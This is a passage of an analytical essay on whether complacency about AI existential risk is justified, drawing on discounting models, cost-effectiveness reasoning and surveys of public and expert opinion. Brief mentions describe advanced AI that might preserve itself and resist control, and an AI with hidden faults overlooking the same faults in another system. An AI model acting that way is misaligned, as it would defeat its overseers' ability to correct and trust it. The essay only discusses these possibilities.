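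OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

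Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid progress, and it makes the hope of AI-assisted safety research much more credible than it was when Hanson gave his interview. Some of that research involves running experiments and searching large amounts of data, which agents can increasingly do. However, researchers presumably hand over tasks they think agents can manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length could be lower. Agents would also struggle more with longer projects. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent working alone would finish it about 2 percent of the time. In practice, people are still needed to correct agents' mistakes.

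In September OpenAI said that its staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If that remains true, AI-assisted safety research will need people who already know which questions to ask and how to recognize a wrong answer. The field-building that Ord wanted to start early produces such people. Researchers would also have trouble trusting the AI, because an AI with hidden faults might overlook the same faults in another system, and anyone who could reliably detect this would already have solved much of the safety problem.

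If the person in the running example became 95 percent sure of a later solution, perhaps because they expected AI to find it, their beliefs would warrant a concern of 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.024, down from 0.24. That would explain most of the drop to the 0.01 they actually give. An even chance of a later solution is a reasonable guess given the evidence in 2026. Being nearly certain of one would require evidence that safety research can keep up with an accelerating technology, and neither METR nor OpenAI has shown that it can.

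## Tractability and the competing claims of present problems

Even someone who expects no later solution may have good reason to spend nothing on a severe and probable hazard. The next dollar or hour is worth spending on the hazard only if the good it would do there (its marginal value) exceeds the good it would do in its best other use (its opportunity cost).

### Where the next dollar does most

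Suppose a foundation has $10 million to give away. It could buy bed nets against a disease that kills half a million people a year and save one life for every $5,000, or 2,000 lives. Or it could pay for research on a hazard that has a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people in 30 years. The hazard is the bigger problem, with 100 million expected deaths compared with 15 million from the disease over the same period.

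But other people already spend $1 billion on the hazard, and spending 1 percent more would lower the expected deaths by only one part in 100,000. The grant would therefore prevent 1,000 expected deaths, so the foundation should buy the bed nets.

Now suppose that other people spend only $100 million on the hazard. The grant would then increase spending by 10 percent instead of 1 percent. If each extra percent does about as much good as before, the grant would prevent about 10,000 expected deaths, five times as many as the bed nets would. The grant makes a larger difference because others are spending less on the hazard, which is just as severe, likely and distant as before.

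Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a hazard is and still be right to treat it differently, if one of them has a better use for the money. Neglecting a hazard can also become more reasonable as other people start to take it seriously.

### Ng's comparison with Mars

The best-known argument of this kind about AI comes from Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He imagined a crowded colony there, hundreds of years from now, where people were dying of pollution. The problem would be pressing by then, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng repeated the comparison at a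 San Francisco conference in March 2016.

Ng argued that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he could see no useful way to work on it, not that deaths on Mars would matter less because they came later. He thought human-level AI would need very different methods because translation programs had read far more text than any human could and still translated worse. His claim about timing now looks weak. On Ord's median forecast, transformative AI is only 12 years away. If a Mars colony were that close, working out how many people its air supply could support would be ordinary engineering.

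The second claim was more reasonable in 2015, when even Scott Alexander was unsure that useful work was possible. It is harder to defend now that researchers can study misbehaviour in real AI systems.

Ng thought the bigger worry was that machines would displace workers much faster than industrialization had displaced farm workers. In 2015 that was also largely a forecast, so he was choosing between two future harms and gave priority to the one that seemed closer and easier to do something about.

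### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the attention that catastrophe receives. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack evidence and that governments should prioritize observable harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) says that talk of catastrophe may obscure problems such as strained power grids, exploited workers and invasive surveillance. It adds that strict licensing rules could protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors.

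Good evidence that a harm exists doesn't show that the next dollar would do the most good there, since a government can have excellent records of a problem and no affordable way to reduce it. Present problems do have one advantage, because people can try a remedy and see whether it works. Present and distant harms also overlap. Critics often count people acting on false beliefs among AI's present harms, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports an average estimate of a 12.8 percent chance that this problem will cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

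*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

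The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same warnings changed ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
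| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings had distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, the only statistically significant change was the increase of 0.18. The fall of 0.42 in rated impact had an adjusted P value of 0.051, which is too close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 to ignore, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The P value there implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42. Participants in the third experiment also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and rated the present harms as more likely.

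These experiments measured people's attention, and only after they had read a handful of headlines. They did not measure how institutions divide their budgets. A participant can give both kinds of harm a higher rating, but a regulator with 20 inspectors who assigns 5 to catastrophic risks has 15 left for everything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the result against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require finding out what agencies and foundations cut when they began spending on catastrophic AI risks. They may have cut very little if the warnings brought in money that would never have gone to addressing AI's present harms.

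### If the future stays dangerous

People who want more work on existential risk often say that the danger is high and that preventing it is astronomically important because so many future lives depend on it. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) argued that the first claim undermines the second. If the danger stays high, humanity may survive one catastrophe and then die in another, so preventing the first would protect fewer future lives.

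Suppose that every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Halving this century's risk is then worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. The level of risk cancels out, as it did in the earlier calculation for a single year. If the same effort would instead remove one percentage point in either case, it is worth ten times as much when the risk starts at 2 percent as when it starts at 20.

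The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, illustrates why the length of the danger matters. Someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should do a great deal to survive. If they faced the same daily risk for a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

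The next table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. It assumes a risk of 20 percent per century while the dangerous period lasts.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing the danger is enormous only if the danger ends soon and the world is then extremely safe. Thorstad doubts this will happen. New technology created much of the danger, and later technology will be even more powerful. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but every country benefits from safety no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to let others pay.

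Thorstad's argument is less convincing for AI than for other hazards, because he set aside the possibility that AI itself would end the dangerous period. If people could control an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, it might also be powerful enough to prevent wars and pandemics. He has also conceded in an online discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils makes the value of reducing existential risk astronomical again on many assumptions.

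Even the smallest value in the table equals ten years of wellbeing for the whole world. If the danger fell within the lifetimes of the 8 billion people alive today, cutting it by a tenth would also prevent 160 million expected deaths among them.

### Deaths during a delay

Anyone who counts only people alive today avoids Thorstad's difficulty but faces another competing claim. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom counts deaths during a delay as part of the harm of delaying. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

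In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it they would have 1,400, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once is p, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97 percent, but that threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk drops to 33 percent.

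Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18 percent. The chance of success rises from 80 to 82 percent, a gain of one part in 40. But about one person in 40 dies during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel. In Bostrom's full calculation, the best delay is about 8 months. If the risk instead starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a gain of one part in 10, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

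Pure time preference, which usually favours neglecting later harms, makes people more cautious in this model. A discount rate of 3 percent a year greatly reduces the weight of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. At a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. Bostrom notes that the effect can reverse if superintelligence would also make life much better, since impatient people would want that better life sooner.

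He acknowledges the limits of these models. They leave out future generations, whose existence would make extinction a more central concern. They also assume that one decision-maker can set the launch date, although nobody fully controls it. He says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

The paper is about how fast to build AI, which is a separate question from how much to spend on making it safe. People who want new cures soon have an extra reason to want safety research, because it could shorten the wait. At a starting risk of 50 percent, if research halved the risk every year instead of cutting it by a tenth, the best delay before launch would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would be about 3 percent instead of 19.

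### Individuals, governments and developers

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a set of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7 percent a year for ten years. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, well above the cost.

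The cost is about $1,200 for each of 330 million Americans, and the benefit is nearly $2,000 each. But if only one American spent $1,200 on such measures, it would buy them about one 330-millionth of that protection. Someone who cared only about their own safety would therefore be right to vote for a government that made everyone pay, even though they would also be right not to spend the money on their own.

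A more generous person can't justify low effort just by having little influence, since a small donation also costs little. They have to make the same comparison as the foundation with $10 million. For many people it will favour something else, because they could spend a spare hour helping a neighbour but have no obvious way to use it to make AI safer. Nobody can pay attention to every risk, so it is sensible to ignore some that one can barely affect.

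A government has far more influence, though it still needs to know that its spending would work. Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, and their measures would fail the test if the true figure were below about 0.06. They also allow at most $10 billion for AI, so we can learn little about AI in particular from their calculation.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated the best level of spending on AI risk alone. He assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction, assumed that spending could remove half of it, and counted only the interests of people alive today. If the danger is 10 years away, the best level in his model is 15.8 percent of national income a year. If it is 20 years away, the figure drops to 10.2 percent, but the total is larger because the spending lasts twice as long. In this model,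 the main effect of a more distant danger is that people can spread the work over more years.

In other cases, the best amount to spend is nothing. If money were only a fifth as effective as Jones assumed, even the first dollar would cost more than it was worth, despite the same 1 percent risk of extinction. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about risk, effectiveness and the value of life. Spending nothing was best in 33 percent of them, and spending at least 1 percent of national income was best in 65 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of national income. These results depend heavily on the ranges he chose, because nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. A government that accepts a 1 percent risk and spends nothing should therefore be able to explain why it thinks spending would fail.

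Governments also face a version of the individual's problem. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

An AI developer's decisions about testing and release directly change the risk, so it can't claim to lack influence. It may still have little financial reason to be careful, since it keeps much of the profit from moving faster while people everywhere share the danger. Jones thinks this danger to outsiders is huge, and he asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

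## What people's choices and stated reasons show

Possible future solutions, uncertainty and present needs can justify a large discount, but people who worry less about distant hazards may not be thinking of any of these. If they are, they should be able to give them as reasons, and their concern should rise when those reasons get weaker.

### One life now or several later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. Interviewers described two government pollution-control programs that cost the same and said there was only enough money for one. In a typical version, Program A would save 100 lives now and Program B would save 200 lives 25 years from now. Interviewers then asked a second question, with a more attractive Program B for people who had chosen A and a less attractive one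 for people who had chosen B.

Respondents heard different numbers of lives and different delays. From their choices, Cropper and colleagues estimated how many later lives the median respondent needed to match one life now. The last column of the table shows what Sozou's formula would give for a perfectly patient person who expects dangers to disappear at an average rate of 20 percent a year.

| Delay | Later lives needed to match one now | Implied yearly discount rate | Sozou's formula with k = 0.2 |
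|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 2 |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 3 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 6 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 11 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% | 21 |

For delays of up to 50 years, the median answers nearly match those of someone who has no time preference but expects problems to go away. That person would have to expect half of all such dangers to disappear within five years, which is very optimistic for deaths from pollution. People also produced curves of this shape in Enke and colleagues' experiments, which involved no delay. We therefore can't tell from the medians whether people were reasoning about later solutions, being impatient or struggling with the question.

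More extreme answers are easier to interpret. With a delay of 100 years, 47 percent preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 later. Someone could defend that choice by believing there is less than a 1 in 70 chance that people will still need the program in a century. But with a delay of only five years, 18 percent had discount rates above 72 percent a year, which means they would rather save one person now than about 36 people later. It is hard to think of a belief about pollution that would justify this.

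In the national survey, 12 percent of those asked about a ten-year delay said they would never choose the later program, however many lives it saved. Doubt about whether the later program would work doesn't justify that answer unless they were certain it would fail, because a large enough number of lives would outweigh the doubt. Some of them may have refused any trade because they were following a rule, such as that a government must never let 100 people die this year when it could save them, rather than comparing numbers. About 10 percent of respondents chose the later program even when it saved fewer lives.

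People's answers about lives resembled their answers about money. Over five years, the median respondent discounted money at 20 percent a year. People who always took $10,000 now instead of a larger sum later also discounted lives more steeply. They may be impatient, or they may distrust any promise about the future. Respondents who were asked about lives first had discount rates about 20 percent lower than those who were asked about money first, although the order gave them no information about pollution.

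### The reasons people gave

Cropper and colleagues asked people who had chosen the present program both times to explain why in their own words. The table gives the main answers.

| Reason | National survey (delays of 5 and 10 years) | Washington poll (delays of 25 and 50 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress will provide ways to save people later | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| One should live day by day | 21.2% | 31.7% |
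| The future is uncertain | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Solve the problem now | 9.7% | – |
| The life saved may be one's own or a relative's | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Other reasons, or don't know | 21.6% | 10.6% |

Defenders of discounting justify it by citing progress and uncertainty. These two reasons make up about a third of the answers in the national survey and nearly half in the Washington poll. "Living day by day" sounds more like pure time preference, although some people may have meant that present problems should come first.

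The differences between the two surveys mildly support the defenders. Over 25 or 50 years, progress has more time to work and the future is less certain than over 5 or 10, so people asked about the longer delays should cite both reasons more often, and they did. The combined share citing either living day by day or solving the problem now was similar, at 30.9 percent in the national survey and 31.7 percent in the Washington poll. Living day by day alone rose from 21.2 to 31.7 percent, but the Washington poll had no separate category for solving the problem now. The comparison is rough because one survey covered the whole country and the other a single metropolitan area.

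Cropper and colleagues were uneasy about the people who cited progress. In the question, the deaths would happen unless a program prevented them, so anyone who expected a cure by then had rejected the premise. The figure of 45 lives therefore includes an unknown amount of optimism about technology, which is a problem for anyone using the survey to measure pure time preference. But the answers are also evidence that people bring their own beliefs about later solutions to such choices, even when the question rules them out. Suppose a respondent doubted Program B as much as the person in the running example doubts early work, and so gave it 0.24 of full weight. A pure time preference of less than 2 percent a year would then bring the weight down to the median respondent's one-sixth at 25 years.

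Cropper and colleagues suggested another interpretation, that people who mention progress may really feel that future generations should take care of themselves. People can also find excuses for their choices after making them. In the national survey, the 40 percent who said they had considered how the programs would affect them or their families were not significantly more likely than others to choose the present program.

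Among people asked about delays of 25 or 100 years, those with children under 18 at home had discount rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than those without, but the two groups did not clearly differ for delays of 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues think parents want to protect their children while they are still children, and most of those children still will be in 5 years but not in 25. That would be partiality towards particular people, and it would explain a pattern that simple impatience would not produce.

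The explanations also come only from people who chose the same way both times, so they leave out people near the median, who could be persuaded to switch.

### Different questions, different answers

The psychologist Shane Frederick doubted that such surveys showed how much people value future lives. In 2003 he reported asking 401 people to compare present and future lives in several ways. The answers varied enormously, and in response to many versions of the question, people showed no preference for the present generation.

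*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these versions. Frederick asked respondents to choose between two programs that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation, and the second would save 100 in each of the respondent's, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Anyone who gives later lives even slightly less weight, and cares only about the weighted total, should choose the first program, but 80 percent of respondents chose the second.

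People may have chosen the second program because equal shares look fair, without considering how much each generation's lives should count. Graham and colleagues had this concern when they asked nearly 10,000 British adults similar questions. About half of them chose between three health policies. The first would save 3 million lives in the respondent's generation, 2 million in the next and 1 million in the one after. The second would save none in the respondent's generation and 3 million in each of the others. The third would save 2 million in each. Only 13 percent chose the policy that did most for their own generation. When Graham and colleagues changed the third policy to favour later generations, saving 1, 2 and 3 million lives, the share was still only 23 percent. For policies to prevent disastrous floods, it was about 30 percent.

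These results don't prove that people ignore dates. Every policy would run for the same 30 years, so respondents could have pictured their children's generation as young people the policy would soon save. Their answers may then reflect a preference for saving the young, which Cropper and colleagues also found. The median respondent in that research considered saving one 20-year-old equivalent to saving about seven 60-year-olds.

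Still, the contrast is large. The words "200 lives 25 years from now" describe strangers and make people think about what might change in the meantime, while "your grandchildren's generation" brings family to mind and leaves out the delay. Progress, uncertainty and family ties can all be relevant, but each question makes people think of some and forget the others. Many respondents probably had no settled view of how much later lives should count and formed one when the interviewer asked. If so, neither the ratio of 45 to 1 nor the apparent equality in Frederick's version shows the public's considered judgment.

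### Doubt about whether help will work

If people discount future lives because they doubt those lives can be saved, stating the odds should remove much of the discount. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this in six studies with 5,095 American participants. In one study, people chose between a 50 percent chance of saving one person now and some other chance of saving one person in the future. On average, they treated the two as equal when the chance of saving a person 100 years from now was 58.4 percent. For a person 100,000 years from now, the chance had to be 65.5 percent.

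A life a century away therefore had 0.5/0.584, or 86 percent, of the weight of a life now, about the same as under Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year. This small reduction fits the slight drop in sympathy that Coleman and DeSteno found, and it suggests much of the discounting in Cropper's surveys came from doubts about whether the later program would work.

The next study makes that conclusion less secure. Law and colleagues gave another group the same choices, except that the future option would save ten people. If participants had given each of the ten 86 percent of full weight, they would have valued about a 6 percent chance of saving them as much as the option to save one person in the present. Instead, they needed a 51.8 percent chance when the ten people were 100 years away. They seem to have compared the two percentages and almost ignored the number of lives, which is the neglect of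 scale that Yudkowsky described. These answers imply that a life 100 years away has about a tenth of full weight, while Cropper's median respondent gave it about a fiftieth.

The averages also exclude anyone who never switched between the options or who switched back and forth. When the future odds varied, only 154 of 489 participants in the first of these two studies, and 203 of 499 in the second, gave usable answers at all four dates. Those excluded include people who always chose the present, who may have done so because they discount most steeply.

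Law and colleagues describe a double standard in which people accept more uncertainty when saving present lives than when saving future ones. But they acknowledge that this could happen just because people value future lives less. Someone who gives a future life half the weight of a present one will need twice the chance of success before choosing to save it, even if they treat uncertainty the same way in both cases.

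People who don't care much about the future might also tell themselves that nothing they do will help. Law and colleagues tested whether doubt reduces concern or is only an excuse for a lack of it by telling 1,803 people that experts were either 10 or 90 percent certain that present efforts could reduce future risks. Participants who read the higher figure were 33 points more certain themselves, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their support for legal reforms to protect future generations was about 7 points higher than the other group's (d = 0.24), and their sense of moral obligation to future people was about 6 points higher (d = 0.19). An earlier experiment with 960 people found differences of similar size that were not statistically significant.

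Doubt that action would work is one reason that could justify a discount, and people do respond to it, but only weakly. A large gain in confidence produced a small gain in support for action, although some participants may have been judging the laws on other grounds, such as cost or fairness.

In the last study, Law and colleagues tested whether raising people's concern for future generations would reduce their doubt that present efforts could help. About half of the 1,098 participants imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so that it would not hurt anyone later, and then read that people's welfare matters whenever they live. This raised their concern by about 4 points, but their certainty that present efforts could help was almost the same as the control group's (62.7 compared with 61.8). Law and colleagues concluded that doubt is unlikely to be a rationalization for low concern.

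That conclusion is too strong, because the exercise had only a small effect on concern (d = 0.14). Concern and certainty were correlated at about 0.5. Even if that correlation arose entirely because concern raises certainty, the exercise should have raised certainty by only about 0.07 standard deviations, or 2 points. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect a 2-point rise.

The participants' initial answers may be more informative than the effects of the experiments. Before reading what experts thought, people in the larger experiment were on average about 61 percent certain that present efforts could reduce future risks. Read as a probability, that is close to the 0.6 used for the usefulness of early work in the running example. Doubt of this size would reduce concern by about 40 percent. People who give a distant hazard a hundredth of full concern would need to be far more doubtful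 than these participants, or have other reasons.

### Earlier dates for AI

Researchers can also change the forecast date of a hazard and measure whether people worry more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), an experiment with 2,440 American adults. In March 2024 they told groups of participants that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast.

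Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs to AI or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that read forecasts, they found that reading one raised concern but did not change the policies people wanted. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry by itself.

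At first, this seems hard for either side of the dispute to explain. Both would expect people to worry more about a threat two years away than one 36 years away, either because distance reduces concern or because people discount threats that leave more time to find solutions.

Disbelief in the forecasts could explain the result without contradicting either view. According to the university's article, 2060 may have seemed more credible than 2026. Suppose a reader discounts at 5 percent a year and gives the 2060 forecast a 50 percent chance of being right, but the 2026 forecast only 10 percent. After discounting, the 2060 threat gets 0.5 × 0.17, or about 0.09, of full weight, and the 2026 threat gets 0.1 × 0.91, also about 0.09. This reader would report the same worry about both despite discounting steeply and reasoning consistently. The article also says that the forecasts did not meaningfully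 change participants' views on when job losses would occur. If so, the experiment mostly measured whether people believe dates they read in a survey, and it can't show how they would react to a date they accepted.

Some participants may already have expected an early date. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a post about a survey of American attitudes to AI, reports that the public expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. Respondents decided for themselves what the term meant.

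Many people don't expect such AI at all when the survey wording is more demanding. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4 percent thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. Slightly more, 33.9 percent, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so about two-thirds did not expect the hazard that most alarms people who worry about AI. They may be mistaken, but thinking that something will never happen would be enough to explain a lack of worry about it, without psychological distance or time preference.

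Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, which people may treat differently from a catastrophe. Someone who dislikes a universal basic income may still dislike it even if they expect automation soon. Still, their results, like the research on climate change, suggest that making the danger seem closer may not reduce complacency.

### Experts who think AGI is too far away

In Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Most of the experts were academics, and the rest included engineers and safety researchers. On a five-point scale, agreement averaged 3.18 among academics, 2.93 among people in industry and 1.86 among safety researchers.

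The statement is close to the position that critics of complacency have in mind, but agreeing with it doesn't show that distance caused the lack of worry. Field found that agreement with it was highly correlated with other beliefs about AI. The experts fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might try to preserve itself and resist control.

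Someone in the first camp has little reason to worry about AGI whenever it arrives, even if that is next year, because they could still expect to switch it off. Views about methods may also matter, since only 27 percent of the experts thought existing machine learning approaches could produce AGI. A researcher who expects AGI to need an unknown method can reasonably doubt that safety work on today's systems will still be useful, as Ng did in 2015.

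The same correlations would appear if people first decided that they weren't worried and then agreed with whatever supported that view. A survey taken at one time can't separate these possibilities. One way would be to ask the experts when they expect AGI and how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe, then check whether those who expected it later worried less than others who thought it equally dangerous.

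Field's survey also found that 77 percent of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that many did not mean the statement as a blanket dismissal. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. These experts may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or, like Hanson, they may have wanted specialists to study a danger that other people could ignore for now.

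Field suspects that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the scepticism. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15 percent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of those who did not know it. If the research changed the first group's minds, then some people are complacent because they have not heard the arguments. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about how to control it, which could explain the difference.

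The percentages are uncertain. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent replied, so the experts who answered may have been unusually interested in AI safety or annoyed by it. Even if they were a random sample, the 42 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a vivid account of AI in the near future by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opinions changed little, whichever text people read. But only 87 participants continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a very large change in opinion.

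## Which parts of complacency about AI a fair standard can condemn

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *Bias* (2022) that a bias is a systematic departure from a norm. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is biased, while one that reads too high as often as too low is only unreliable. So a critic who calls complacency about AI a bias has to name the norm and show that complacent people tend to depart from it in the same direction.

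Low concern alone can't show this, because even a hundredth of full concern can follow from a person's beliefs.

### Coherence, accuracy and limited time

One possible standard is coherence, which requires people's concern to fit their own beliefs. The person in the running example fails it, because their beliefs warranted 0.24 of full concern and they gave 0.01. A critic can establish this without knowing whether AI is dangerous. But people with foolish beliefs can also meet this standard. For example, someone who is certain that computers will never do anything their programmers did not foresee can consistently ignore AI.

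*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014), by the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris, calls for more attention to accuracy. It points out that in statistics a bias is an average error, and that a biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose one forecaster is right on average about when new AI abilities will arrive, but her errors have a standard deviation of 10 years. Another forecaster's predictions are 3 years too late on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 100 for the first forecaster and 9 + 25 = 34 for the second, so the biased forecaster is much more accurate.

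Nobody can score beliefs about an AI catastrophe this way. A catastrophe would happen at most once, and if its true chance is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the people who ignored the risk will look right. Researchers can score only related beliefs, such as forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain year.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes judging a way of thinking by how well it uses limited time and mental effort. The best strategy leads to the most valuable decisions after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking. Suppose an evening of reading about AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading a citizen to move a $50 donation to a charity where it does $20 more good. The evening is worth $2, so she could reasonably watch a film instead. If the same evening has a 1 percent chance of helping a minister improve a $100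 million program by a tenth, it is worth $100,000. People can use this standard to excuse almost any neglect by saying that thinking takes too much time or effort, unless they have an estimate of what the thinking would be worth.

Kelly also observed that accusations of bias depend heavily on the accuser's own opinions. People convinced that AI will probably kill everyone will see calm people as biased, and calm people will think the same of them. A fair test should therefore not depend on first settling how dangerous AI is. That makes coherence the most useful of the three standards here. Accuracy matters for beliefs we can check, and the value of people's time determines how good an answer we can expect from them.

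### Five tests

These questions test whether a person's reasons support their level of concern:

1. Does their concern change when the date they believe in changes?
2. Have they counted each doubt only once?
3. Would they accept the same reasoning about another hazard?
4. If they rely on a later solution, can they say who will produce it?
5. Can they say what evidence would end the waiting?

People who ignore AI because it is far off should worry more if they come to expect it sooner. Under Sozou's formula with k at 0.05, moving a hazard from 30 years away to 5 raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.8, so their concern should roughly double. If their concern doesn't change, the date was not their real reason for ignoring AI. If it rises fiftyfold, the chance that the danger would go away by itself can't explain why they worried so little before. The test works only if they believe the new date,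 which Menon and Zhang's participants apparently did not.

People can discount a risk twice for the same reason. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and then halves their concern because researchers may find a solution. We can check for double counting by asking what the chance would be if researchers were certain to fail. If the answer is 4 percent, the 2 percent already accounted for a possible solution, and halving their concern counts it again.

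Comparing AI with another hazard can expose reasoning that people accept only when it suits them. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who refuses to fund disease control until a local epidemic appears, because nobody knows when the next pandemic will come. Most people would reject that argument. To accept it for AI, they need to name a relevant difference, such as that pandemics have happened many times and doctors know which preparations work, and not just say that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction.

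People who rely on a later solution should be able to point to somebody with the job, the money and the time to produce it, as a homeowner can point to a fire station. Waiting makes sense only if a warning comes in time, so people who wait should know what warning they are waiting for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a method for choosing warning signs in advance that combines experts' judgments with diagrams of how one advance leads to another. Choosing the signs beforehand helps because it is easy to decide after each advance that it wasn't the important one.

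If someone fails a test, the reason they gave doesn't support their level of concern, though they may have a better one they didn't mention. It is also possible to pass all five tests and still be wrong about AI.

### How complacent people are in 2026

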